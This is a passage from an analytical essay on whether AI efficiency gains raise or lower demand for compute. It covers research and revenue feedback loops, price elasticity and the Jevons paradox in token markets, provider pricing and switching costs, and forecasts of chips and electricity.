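Gains can also stall when AI can improve only some steps, because the compute used by the other steps still counts toward the total. Suppose a training run spends 800 chip-hours on steps that AI can improve and 200 on steps that it can't. Making the improvable steps ten times as efficient cuts the total from 1,000 chip-hours to 280, a 3.6-fold gain. Another tenfold improvement in the same steps cuts it only to 208. However much AI improves those steps, the total gain can't exceed fivefold.

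Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the remaining steps. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in model-serving software, and less in designing new architectures, where checking a result takes large experiments. The savings measured so far fit this view, since nearly all came from tuning code.

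Some methods help only in large training runs, which makes progress depend on chips in another way. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Gundlach's team, put the efficiency gain at about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If training runs stopped growing and efficiency then rose only 1.5-fold a year, while research effort still tripled, the threshold would be 42 per cent a point. Small-scale experiments may be a poor guide to training at a large but constant scale, so the true figure could be much lower.

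Methods whose benefits appear only in large models increase the compute that research needs. If researchers can predict a method's effect from tests a thousandth the size of a frontier run, they can run a thousand tests with the compute of one frontier run. If they can't, they have to run larger tests, and AI researchers who produce more ideas will need more compute to sort the good ones from the bad.

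### Revenue that buys more chips

Better models also earn more money, which can pay for more chips than the fixed supply assumed so far. Those chips make the next models better, even if AI does none of the research. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of this revenue loop to the strength of the research loop, so the two together can sustain acceleration when neither could alone.

The extra chips help in two ways, by making training runs larger and by speeding up research. If compute is three quarters of research effort and v is the proportional rise in revenue from each extra ECI point, the condition becomes roughly

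0.56 + 6.5v + (¾ × 6.5v) > 1, so v > 0.04.

A laboratory would then meet the condition if its revenue rose by more than about 4 per cent per point. If research gains only 2 per cent per point instead of 9, revenue would have to rise by more than about 7.5 per cent per point.

Anthropic seems to pass both tests easily. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. If its models gained 3 or 4 ECI points in that time, revenue grew by 10 to 14 per cent for each point.

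But this comparison makes the loop look stronger than it is. Some of the new revenue would have come without a better model, because it came from customers who had just started using AI or had switched from a competitor. The condition also assumes that a company's chips grow in proportion to its revenue, but an extra dollar of revenue buys less when the company needs the compute quickly. Anthropic's compute bill rose from 48 to 58 per cent of revenue in the same quarter, and about half of it was for short-term contracts, which the company says cost significantly more than long-term ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss.

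Laboratories can also get chips before they have earned the money to pay for them. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Epoch AI concludes from arrangements like this that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Borrowing makes the loop faster, but it also makes demand for chips depend on what investors expect AI to earn, so demand could fall abruptly if those expectations fell.

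One company can increase its computing power faster than the world's chip supply grows by taking a larger share of that supply. The leading laboratories can all do this for a time, since they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. After that, as Epoch AI points out, continued scaling would require chip production and data-centre construction to accelerate, even though investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

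*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these loops for the whole economy. In the model, growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, which in such models means growth without limit in a finite time. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

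Full automation of software research is a large assumption, even if the 5 per cent sounds modest. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The simulation does show why a weak research loop doesn't by itself rule out acceleration, but it can't show whether factories, power stations and planning permission would keep up.

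AI could also speed up the supply of chips more directly, by designing better ones or automating the factories. In 2025, Forethought gave subjective estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI has automated the research: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The two loops it rated more likely to do so would add to the number or quality of chips, whereas the software loop doesn't need any new ones.

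### What each outcome means for chips

If AI labour and experiments are complements, laboratories will need more experimental compute to benefit from their AI researchers. A shortage of chips would then slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training runs. If labour and experiments are substitutes, a laboratory could reach a given research goal with fewer experiments. It would still have reason to buy chips, because its AI researchers run on them and because more labour can make experiments more useful. In the earlier example with σ at 2, ten times the labour makes an extra hour of experimental compute about twice as useful.

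Self-sustaining acceleration would make progress possible without more chips, but it could also make chips extremely valuable. Suppose a chip-hour costs $3 and does work worth $5. If better algorithms double the amount of work, the same hour does $10 worth of work at the old price. The hour is then worth more than before unless the price of the work falls by half or more. A company in this position would want more chips, and if manufacturers couldn't supply them quickly, much of the extra demand would show up as higher chip prices.

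The effect would be smaller if AI improved mainly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce most economic value. If only the narrow capabilities accelerated, laboratories would have many uses for research compute but little extra revenue to pay for it. Their demand for chips would then depend on how long investors would wait for the broad capabilities.

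## How demand responds when AI becomes cheaper

Investors can pay for chips for a while, but eventually most of the money has to come from customers. If a task takes a tenth as much compute as before, total compute falls unless customers run at least ten times as many tasks. Whether they do depends partly on the price and partly on what the newest models can do for them.

### The elasticity rule

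Economists describe the response with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in use that follows a 1 per cent fall in price. If e is constant, the number of tasks is proportional to p^(−e), where p is the price of a task. Let c be the compute that a task needs. If the price falls in proportion to c, then

total compute = c × tasks, which varies as c × c^(−e) = c^(1 − e).

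For a tenfold efficiency gain, c falls to 0.1 and the rule gives:

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Falls to 32% |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The extra use is called the rebound effect. At an elasticity of 0.5, total compute falls by 68 per cent instead of 90 per cent, so the rebound cancels about a quarter of the saving. Total compute rises only if the elasticity is above 1, a result known as the Jevons paradox.

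Better models also increase use, and they would do so even if prices never changed. To keep the two effects apart, the rule needs another factor:

total compute = A × c^(1 − e),

where A is the amount of work people would give AI at the old price, relative to before. If better models raise A fivefold while compute per task falls tenfold and the elasticity is 0.5, total compute rises by 58 per cent. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that efficiency had increased the demand for chips, but without the efficiency gain, demand would have risen fivefold.

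The rule also assumes that compute is the whole cost of a task, but often somebody has to check the result, and their time doesn't get cheaper. If a task takes $1 of compute and $9 of checking, a tenfold efficiency gain lowers the full cost only from $10 to $9.10. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, use would rise by 15 per cent, and total compute would fall to about 12 per cent of its old level. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's idea to the use of AI for evaluating work, predicts a rise in use only where such complementary costs don't dominate and organisations have a lot of evaluation they want but can't afford.

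### From coal to agents

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had made Britain burn more coal, because cheap steam power was worth using in more places. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his general rule that "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption". Britain was also industrialising and would have wanted more power anyway, so the coal figures combine the effect of efficiency with growth in demand that would have happened regardless, as the figures for AI do.

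*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a mechanism specific to AI agents. In the model, AI developers sell tokens to firms that build agents. Those firms choose how long an agent reasons, how much it keeps in memory and how many tools it uses. More elaborate designs produce better work but use more tokens. When tokens get cheaper, more elaborate designs become worth their cost, so firms use more tokens per task and sell more tasks.

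The two responses compound. If halving the price leads to 30 per cent more tasks and 60 per cent more tokens per task, token use rises 2.08-fold. The elasticities are about 0.4 for tasks and 0.7 for tokens per task, and total compute would fall with only one of these responses.

Zhang and Zhang simulated a sudden halving of the price of tokens. Agents' reasoning became 45 per cent deeper, their memory grew by 38 per cent and their use of tools by 25 per cent. The elasticity of token use was 1.42. At that elasticity, halving the compute per token would raise total compute by about a third.

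The model shows that demand could be very elastic even without many new customers, but the figure of 1.42 depends on the parameters that Zhang and Zhang chose. Their simulated firms know every price and redesign their agents as soon as one changes, while a real firm may need months to rebuild and test a product. The paper calls the result an empirical verification, but it uses no data on how customers behaved.

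### What happens when a seller cuts its price

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many models. Several companies often host the same open model there at different prices, which allows a fairly clean comparison because the product is nearly identical. The team used 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens each host sold. They controlled for lasting differences between hosts and for anything that affected all hosts of a model on the same day. When a host's price fell by 1 per cent relative to the others, its token sales rose by 1.11 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.5 per cent.

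Much of that response must come from buyers switching hosts, which doesn't increase total use. Some of it may be automatic, because OpenRouter's software favours cheaper hosts when the buyer hasn't picked one. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore smaller, and Demirer and colleagues read their result as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run. A firm won't build a new product because tokens were cheaper for a day, but it might after prices have fallen for a year.

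A later version of Zhang and Zhang's paper, retitled *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, also uses OpenRouter data. Across 261 model versions, a 1 per cent lower price went with about 0.7 per cent more use, after allowing for differences in ability. That is half the elasticity in the earlier simulation, although it too mostly measures switching between models. Zhang and Zhang warn that the estimate is too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. They also note that if customers were this insensitive to price, a seller could earn more by raising its price, which is a reason to suspect that the true response is stronger.

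Larger price cuts might lead people to use AI for things they would not otherwise do. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a 50 per cent discount on two of OpenAI's models, the mid-range Terra and the small Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenAI also cut both models' list prices on 30 July, so for most of the period Terra cost 60 per cent less than before and Luna 90 per cent less. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Sol, the largest model in the family, stayed at full price, and its use rose only 1.1-fold.

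These increases were large enough to raise spending about 2.2-fold for Terra and 1.4-fold for Luna. But both models were less than three weeks old when the discount began, and use of a popular new model usually grows regardless of price. Some customers may also have moved existing work from OpenAI's own service to OpenRouter to get the discount.

Terra and Luna together went from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' share. Most of the large competitors still sold slightly more tokens than before, so at least some of the new use was probably additional rather than taken from competitors. The amount is unclear because nobody knows how fast the competitors would have grown without the discount.

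When the discount ended, the price of both models doubled, though the list-price cuts remained. Over the next six days, customers used 38% more Terra and Luna tokens a day than the average during the discount. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, so the growth came from relatively few large accounts. These customers evidently expanded their use for reasons other than price, although the discount may have attracted some of them in the first place.

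Demirer and colleagues found a more convincing case of a cheap model bringing in new work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use rose by almost as much as use of the previous version fell. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, the same month, and its use grew without a visible drop in use of other leading models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, had already found that some releases mainly attract new users while others mainly replace existing models. However, OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and some of its new use may have moved from outside the platform.

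### Why rising use is not enough to prove a rebound

Most public arguments for the Jevons paradox rely on simpler evidence. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that an index of spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, although token prices had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025, while use rose to 5.5 times its earlier level.

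Anyone can turn such figures into an elasticity by assuming that price explains the whole change in use. The results vary wildly:

| Case | Price | Token use | Elasticity if price explained everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, December 2024 to December 2025 | Halved | 5.5 times | 2.5 |
| OpenRouter, Terra during the discount | Down 60% | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
| OpenRouter, Luna during the discount | Down 90% | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
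| OpenRouter, both models after the discount | Doubled | 1.38 times | −0.5 |

The last figure is absurd because it implies that higher prices make customers use more tokens. The other figures contain the same error, but it is less obvious. If better models and new customers would have quadrupled the use in Bain's figures at the old price, the price cut accounts for only the remaining 1.4-fold rise, and the elasticity is about 0.5. The data therefore fit a strong rebound and a weak one equally well.

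Bain's explanation leans towards better models. Companies upgraded to the newest ones instead of keeping the savings, and teams that came to trust AI with harder tasks gave it more of them. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, shows in *Jevons or Bust* that token prices fell to about a third of their earlier level while paid use rose, but concedes that it is a little hard to tell whether one caused the other. whoisnnamdi reports in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that price explains only 18 per cent of the variation in token use within a given model.

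The prices customers paid show that they took most of the improvement in AI as better models and only a little of it as cheaper tokens. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed fairly level through 2025. Use still grew quickly. In Zhang and Zhang's later data, which run to October 2026, the price of a given level of ability fell by 71 per cent a year, while the average price paid fell by only 17 per cent.

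Efficiency still contributed to this growth, because better methods let developers offer a stronger model for the same compute. In the formula, this raises A and leaves c roughly unchanged. Every additional token still requires chips, so total compute can rise quickly even if customers hardly care about price. A forecaster has to split an efficiency gain between less compute per task and better models, because counting all of it as both would count the same gain twice.

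In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the energy used to train 234 AI models and found that it had grown exponentially despite more efficient chips and methods. They consider this consistent with a rebound, in which developers use each saving to build a larger model. But some developers would have built larger models even without the savings, at least for as long as they could afford to, because they were competing to have the best one.

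### What followed DeepSeek's release

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, at around a tenth of the price of leading Western models. Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia's share price fell by 17 per cent in a day. The large cloud companies then spent more on data centres that year than they had planned, and R1 became a common example of the Jevons paradox.

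The OpenRouter data don't show demand responding to a general fall in prices. Zhang and Zhang tried to use DeepSeek's release to measure that response, but competitors barely changed their list prices. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 83 per cent of paid revenue on the platform at an unchanged price. Anthropic then released the next version while competitors released comparable models, and within a month the older model's share had fallen by three quarters. DeepSeek's models did become popular, accounting for a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens at their peak in mid-2025.

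DeepSeek had also published its method for training a model to reason, and reasoning models write many more tokens per answer. Demand for chips could therefore have risen after R1 because AI had become more useful and its answers had become longer, even if no customer had responded to a lower price. The episode shows that a large efficiency gain needn't reduce investment in chips, but it doesn't establish the stronger conclusions many people drew from it.

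### How efficiency could outrun demand

Demand for some tasks can run out. Once a company has translated its manuals, cheaper tokens give it little reason to translate them again, and if its current model is already good enough, a stronger one has nothing to improve. Demirer and colleagues found that customers used much weaker models for translation and trivia than for programming. Nine tenths of all tokens came from models clearly below the best available. For tasks with limited demand, efficiency gains are likely to reduce compute use unless customers find new uses.

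Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computation in data centres grew by 550 per cent but their electricity use grew by only about 6 per cent, according to figures cited in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025). Efficiency nearly kept up with demand as demand for each new service, such as video streaming, approached its limit.

Wiesner and colleagues think reasoning models will break this pattern, because extra computation keeps improving their answers. They argue that even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would go into deeper reasoning and more use. This is plausible for hard problems in mathematics or drug design, where a better answer may be worth millions, but much less so for ordinary work. In the shopping test described earlier, an agent with memory gained only about 5 percentage points by making five attempts instead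 of one. At some point, another attempt isn't worth buying even at a low price.

Budgets are a more immediate limit. Rogelberg writes that Uber used up its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. For an employee who always reaches the cap, the elasticity of demand is exactly 1. Halving the price doubles the tokens the employee can buy, and if the price falls in proportion to the compute each token needs, Uber's use of chips stays the same. A fixed budget therefore prevents the Jevons paradox, but total compute would fall only if the company lowered the cap as prices dropped or its employees ran out of useful things to ask for.

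Companies can also save compute by sending routine work to smaller models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) suggests using Sol to plan a programming job and Luna to write and test the code. If a company moves 80 per cent of its tokens to a model that needs a tenth as much compute per token, its total compute use falls to 28 per cent of what it was. With the same split between models, it would have to use about 3.6 times as many tokens to return to its original compute use.

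So far, customers have used cheap models less than the price gap would suggest. In OpenRouter data studied by Nagle and Yue (2025), closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Tunguz (2025) takes the steady share of closed models as a sign that price matters little in critical work. It also means that customers could still save a lot by switching to cheaper models. If budgets tighten and more companies learn which jobs a small model can do, chip demand could fall even without new technology.

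Optical fibre is the most worrying precedent. *Jevons or DWDM?*, from the newsletter divergentcompute, compares AI with the building boom of 1996 to 2001, when telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay cable. Engineers then found ways to send many signals through a fibre at once, each on its own colour of light. This technique, dense wavelength-division multiplexing (DWDM), raised the capacity of fibre already in the ground by a factor of 10 to 100. If each fibre can carry 50 times as much and traffic grows eightfold, a network needs less than a sixth as many fibres.

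Internet traffic grew throughout the telecom crash, but capacity grew faster. The price of carrying data collapsed, and telecom companies couldn't repay their debts from their remaining revenue. Rising use therefore offers little protection to someone who has borrowed to buy chips. They need revenue to rise while prices fall, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 1 or enough growth in demand from better models.

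Software can raise the output of installed chips, much as the new equipment did for installed fibre. But developers can also use spare chips to improve AI's output, by running a larger model or letting it reason for longer, whereas spare network capacity doesn't make a phone call better. Chips also age much faster than fibre, so a surplus would not last for decades.

AI companies' revenue doesn't yet look like that of the fibre companies. Anthropic's rose by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But divergentcompute estimates that token prices had fallen by only about 6 per cent that year at the time of writing, so falling prices haven't tested this growth much. The test would be much harder if efficiency improved quickly and the best models didn't.

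### Who keeps the savings

The elasticity rule applies only if providers pass the saving on to customers. OpenAI cut its prices in July 2026 after Sol, supervised by people, rewrote some of the company's serving software. According to OpenAI, the rewrite helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent, and Sol's experiments made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. If the two gains are separate, together they reduce the cost per token by about 30 per cent.

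Prices did not follow that figure. Luna's fell by 80 per cent and Terra's by 20, while Sol's stayed the same and customers could now pay double for faster answers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open models, which compete most directly with small models. Prices of top models have been rising. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

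A provider that keeps its price after a saving in computing power can still use all its chips if customers are waiting for capacity, because it can serve more of them at the old price. Chip use stays at the maximum until the queue is gone, and after that it depends on the price again.

Continual learning could make it easier for providers to keep the savings by making it harder for customers to switch. Dwarkesh Patel points out in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's coding agent and finish it with Anthropic's. Zhang and Zhang found that a typical leading model lost 91 per cent of its share of OpenRouter's tokens between its fourth and fifty-second weeks, mostly to newer models from other companies. Patel expects this to change once a model has spent months learning a customer's business. Switching would then be like replacing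 an experienced employee with a new one who needs training, so providers could charge more.

To see how this affects the rebound, suppose every provider can do a task for $1 and charges new customers that price. Retraining another provider's system would cost an established customer the equivalent of 50 cents a task, so its current provider can charge it up to $1.50. If better software then cuts every provider's cost to 10 cents, rivals will offer the task for 10 cents, and the established customer will pay up to 60 cents.

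Compute per task has fallen tenfold, but this customer's price has fallen only 2.5-fold. At an elasticity of 1.5, the customer buys about four times as many tasks, and its total compute use falls to 40 per cent of what it was. Without the cost of switching, its price would also have fallen tenfold, and it would have bought 32 times as many tasks and used 3.2 times as much compute. The same efficiency gain, with the same elasticity, can therefore raise or lower the demand for chips depending on how easily customers can switch providers.

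Savings from the learning itself are even less likely to reach the customer. If experience lets the agent do the $1 task with 40 per cent less compute, a rival's untrained agent still needs a full dollar's worth of compute. The present provider therefore has no competitive reason to lower its price, so the lower cost produces no rebound in demand. Use could still grow at the same price because the trained agent does better work.

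Whether customers benefit when an agent learns to use fewer tokens also depends on how the provider charges. Customers who pay by the token benefit automatically unless the provider raises the price per token, but customers who pay by the task or by the month don't automatically benefit.

Customers can foresee the trap, and Patel expects them to try to avoid it, but he thinks many will accept it because the alternative is an AI that never learns their business. Firms that refuse to share their work for training may not get a provider's best models. Patel expects firms that agree to receive subsidies, which would give them part of the later profit in advance, so early use could grow quickly even if prices stay high afterwards.

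A customer's bargaining position also depends on where the system stores what it has learned. The customer can take plain-text notes to a competing provider, though the new model may not use them as well. It could also move an adapter for an open model to another of the roughly 90 companies that Demirer and colleagues counted selling inference in late 2025, provided the new host runs the same base model. But it can't take learning stored in a closed model's weights. Some skills may be hard to write down, so the most useful learning could also make it hardest for customers to get a lower price.

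## What follows for forecasts of compute demand

Forecasters rarely know how customers will respond to lower prices or how much of the savings providers will keep, so they usually start from something easier to estimate, such as past spending, chip production or the work people might give AI. Each starting point involves an assumption about efficiency, which forecasters often leave unstated.

### How forecasters build their numbers

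The simplest way to forecast compute demand is to extend a trend. This has worked well for spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Their capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But the trend already includes past efficiency gains and the extra use that came with them, so extending it assumes that both continue in the same proportion. A forecaster who then subtracts the usual yearly improvement in algorithms counts that improvement twice.

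A forecast also depends on whose trend it extends. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Over three years, OpenAI's rate gives a 64-fold increase and the world's rate a 27-fold increase. A laboratory can't outgrow the world for long, because its share of the total keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which two laboratories together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Their share reaches 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

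Another method is to count the chips that factories can make, or the power that data centres can get. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them to H100 equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000, but their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents.

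Even an accurate chip count doesn't determine how much work the chips can do. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Forecasting demand from a chip count also requires assuming that buyers will want every chip the factories make.

Forecasters can instead count tasks. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's roughly 30 million software engineers might want if the 47 per cent who used AI daily all used it as heavily as staff at the largest technology companies. Its estimates ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The high end is based on reports that some Apple engineers may use $300 of tokens a day. That buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 but only 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7, so the choice of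 model alone changes the estimate fivefold.

### Supply and demand in 2026

Epoch AI compared these estimates with what the world's chips could produce. Token use was growing around tenfold a year and serving capacity 3.4-fold, so compute per token must have fallen by a factor of about 2.9 if the chips were equally busy at the start and end of the year. If many chips were idle at the start, the fall could have been smaller.

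At the end of 2025, the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce about 6 billion output tokens a second with the 25,000-token prompts typical of coding agents. If the engineers' demand grew tenfold a year from then, it would overtake supply within five months on the high estimate and after about three years on the low one. With 128,000-token prompts, the chips could meet only an eighth of the high estimate. Other chips make up about 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and if they performed equally well on this work, including them would push the projected shortage back by about ten months.

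Supply now seems to be growing more slowly than the May figure implies. In October, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total stock will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too, less than the 3.3-fold Epoch AI had estimated for the period since 2022.

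Memory and the links between chips often limit agents with long contexts. Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to an Epoch AI index that counts both as well as compute, while compute alone grew 2.6-fold. A forecast made only in FLOP would therefore have understated growth in capacity for agents by a factor of 1.8. Even 4.6-fold is well below the recent tenfold growth in token use, which can continue only if compute per token keeps falling.

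### How one chip forecast has done

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, came with a detailed *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to produce 1.65 times as much chip area, which together would increase computing power about 2.2-fold a year. He thought the limits would be high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processor.

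| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate or plan |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold |
| Growth in yearly additions, 2024 to 2025 | 2.2-fold | 2.7-fold |
| AI data-centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Leading company's power at the end of 2027 | About 10 GW | OpenAI plans for "low double-digit" GW |

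Dean came close on the size of the stock, partly because he started from too high a figure and then expected slower growth than took place. He started from 8.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's estimates imply about 6.7 million. If new sales also grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add about 33 million, compared with the 25 million he forecast, and bring the total to about 53 million, compared with his forecast of 40 million.

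His power estimate was reasonable too. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the requirement at over 10 gigawatts for a somewhat smaller stock of chips.

The result is better evidence of Dean's understanding of factories than of demand, because chips were scarce and sales would probably have been much the same if each chip had handled twice as many tasks. His forecasts of how a laboratory will use its chips are a harder test. He expects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use about 35 per cent of its compute for research experiments, 20 per cent for generating training data and 5 to 10 per cent for running automated researchers. He says these figures depend heavily on the rapid progress in the scenario.

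His model also implies slower growth after 2027. Until then, AI chips can take capacity from other products in the most advanced factories. He expects this source of growth to run out, and growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year. With the same gains in chip efficiency, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Extending the present 2.5-fold rate for three years beyond 2027 would give more than three times as much new computing power as his model implies.

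### What an electricity forecast assumes

The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts electricity use, which depends partly on software efficiency, chip efficiency and construction delays. The IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, forecasts that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It forecasts that use by AI-focused data centres will triple over the same period.

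The IEA's central forecast is close to the one it published in 2025, and growth of 17 per cent that year matched its projections. This could have happened even if the agency was wrong about software. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to serving the same mix of tasks, people would have had to run 15 times as many. Model providers reported only three times as many active users, so most of the difference must come from heavier use per person, more demanding tasks and training.

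A forecast that counts tasks can be badly wrong if the mix of tasks changes. The IEA estimates that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. But video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query. If just 1 per cent of those queries became tasks that use a thousand times as much, the total would rise about elevenfold, to 44 TWh.

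Forecasts of electricity use and computing power can also each seem reasonable but be incompatible once chip efficiency is considered. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres triples in five years, as the IEA forecasts, it grows by an average of 25 per cent a year. For computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, the energy used per unit of computation would then have to halve annually. In Dean's forecast, the power needed per H100 equivalent falls by only about 19 per cent a year. At that rate, the electricity use forecast by the IEA would support a ninefold increase in computing power by 2030, whereas growth of 2.5-fold a year would produce a 98-fold increase.

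The electricity used per unit of AI compute may have roughly halved in 2025, when the stock of AI compute tripled and electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by half. But companies install chips months after buying them, and many buyers moved to a more efficient generation that year. A halving every year until 2030 seems unlikely, so either chip growth will slow or electricity use will exceed the IEA's central forecast.

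The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects construction to be the main constraint in the near term. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging as bottlenecks. The IEA sees more room for faster growth after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded. It also publishes cases that assume different rates of adoption and efficiency. Its 2025 cases ranged from 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035.

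### Forecasting during a shortage

When chips are scarce, usage records measure how much computing providers could supply, which may be much less than customers wanted. Anthropic has cut quotas at busy hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. According to Epoch AI, chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, although rents for existing chips normally fall as better ones arrive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

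Suppose a provider's chips can handle 100 jobs an hour, but customers want 150 at the current price. If better software lets the same chips handle 130, every chip stays busy and unmet demand falls from 50 jobs an hour to 20. After another 30% improvement, the chips can handle 169 jobs an hour, and about a tenth of that capacity is idle unless customers find new uses for it.

These customers wanted the same 150 jobs throughout. During the first improvement, efficiency and use both rose by 30 per cent. A forecaster who looked only at those figures would conclude that the efficiency gain had created enough new demand to use up the saving. The forecaster would then expect the second improvement to raise use by another 30 per cent, and would overestimate the need for chips.

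A forecaster who made the reverse mistake, treating the original 100 jobs as all demand, would have expected the first improvement to leave almost a quarter of the chips idle. While jobs are waiting, efficiency gains shorten the queue before they reduce chip use, so rents, quotas and waiting times are better signs of a fall in demand than the amount of compute in use.

### An illustrative year

If an ordinary year resembles the first section's example, token use grows tenfold and compute per token falls to a third, so serving takes 3.3 times as much compute. Epoch AI's figures for tokens and capacity imply a similar fall in compute per token.

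Suppose continual learning also cuts the tokens each task needs by 30 per cent. If customers run the same number of tasks as they otherwise would, compute grows only 2.3-fold. If the price per task also falls by 30 per cent and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers run 1.7 times as many tasks, and compute grows 4.0-fold. The elasticity applies only to the extra saving, because the original tenfold growth already includes how customers respond to the ordinary fall in cost.

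AI-driven research could reduce compute per token further. The last column of the table shows the case where this research halves it again, so that it falls sixfold over the year instead of threefold.

| Elasticity | Ordinary year | With learning | With learning and faster research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 times | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
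| 1.5 | 3.3 times | 4.0 times | 5.6 times |

For a single year, the rows with elasticities below 1 seem more likely, because the measured elasticities near 1 mostly reflect switching between sellers. Over several years, demand could well respond more strongly.

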